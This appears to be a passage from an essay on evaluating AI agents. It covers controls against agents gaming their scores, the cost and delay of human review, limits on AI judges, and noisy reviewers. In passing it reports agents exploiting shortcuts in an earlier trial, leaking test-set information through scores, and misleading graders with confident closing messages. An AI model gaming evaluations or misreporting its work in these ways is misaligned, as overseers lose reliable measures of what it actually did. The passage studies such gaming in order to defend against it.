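*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes precautions against gaming in a project where agents repeatedly improve scientific machine-learning models. The agent that improves the models has no access to the test set. A second agent calculates the score with standard code, and a third reads the records for signs of gaming. The researchers checked the third agent's verdicts against human ones. An earlier trial without these controls had exposed several shortcuts. Isolating the first agent prevents it from reading the answers,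 but it could still gradually learn about the test set if anyone gives it the test scores.

A simpler rule may be enough for most companies. A separate group of staff holds the outcome measure, reports results rarely and draws a fresh sample for each report. Once developers have tuned a system on a sample, the company should count that sample as training data.

### Cost and delay

Human judgement is slow. GDPval's comparisons take about an hour each, and at that rate one expert would need five working weeks to give 200 verdicts.

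A team can use those hours better by choosing which work the experts check. In the invented case with the lenient grader, people had passed nothing that the grader failed. If that holds generally, the experts need to check only work that the grader passed. Using all 200 verdicts on that work would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points, less than half the standard error with the weighted correction. The team would still have to check some of the failed work, because the grader may sometimes reject good answers. Even if the experts found nothing good among 100 failures, up to 3% of all failures could plausibly be good.

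Better statistics can't eliminate the need for human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved the limit Hardt describes, that a judge can save at most half the human labels unless it is more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Evaluating the newest models will therefore still take a lot of human work.

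Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of an evaluation should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents. This is persuasive for a hospital choosing a sepsis alert, but much less so for a developer comparing two drafts of a prompt. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that ordinary benchmarks are fine for quick, low-stakes work.

Delay is a harder problem, because a company may replace a model before its long-term results arrive. Those results are still useful for checking the early signs used as a surrogate. If those signs correctly predicted renewals for the last three agents, the company has some reason to trust them for the fourth. Companies could instead release systems quickly and watch for problems, but Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that monitoring detects harm only after it has begun.

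### Noisy reviewers and imperfect outcomes

Reviewers disagree with one another and with themselves. If their mistakes are random and equally common in both directions, a larger sample averages them out. But when success is rare, even a few wrong acceptances can dominate the result. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of good work and 5% of bad work, and they accept 6.5% of an agent's output. If the true success rate is t, then

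0.065 = 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t)

which gives a true rate of 2%. About three-quarters of what the reviewers accepted is bad.

METR used human patches to measure how often its maintainers rejected good work. An evaluator can also mix in work known to be bad to measure how often reviewers accept it. The same checks apply when cheaper reviewers stand in for experts. Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many expert labels a substitute judge can save applies to any such judge, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model being evaluated save no more labels than a weak AI judge does.

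The last objection is that every outcome measure is a proxy too, which is true of the count of chronic conditions and even of the broadband inspections. An imperfect second measure can still be useful, as long as its mistakes differ from the grader's. A confident closing message could mislead both the grader and a broadband inspector who reads only the agent's messages, but it would not mislead an inspector who tests the line.
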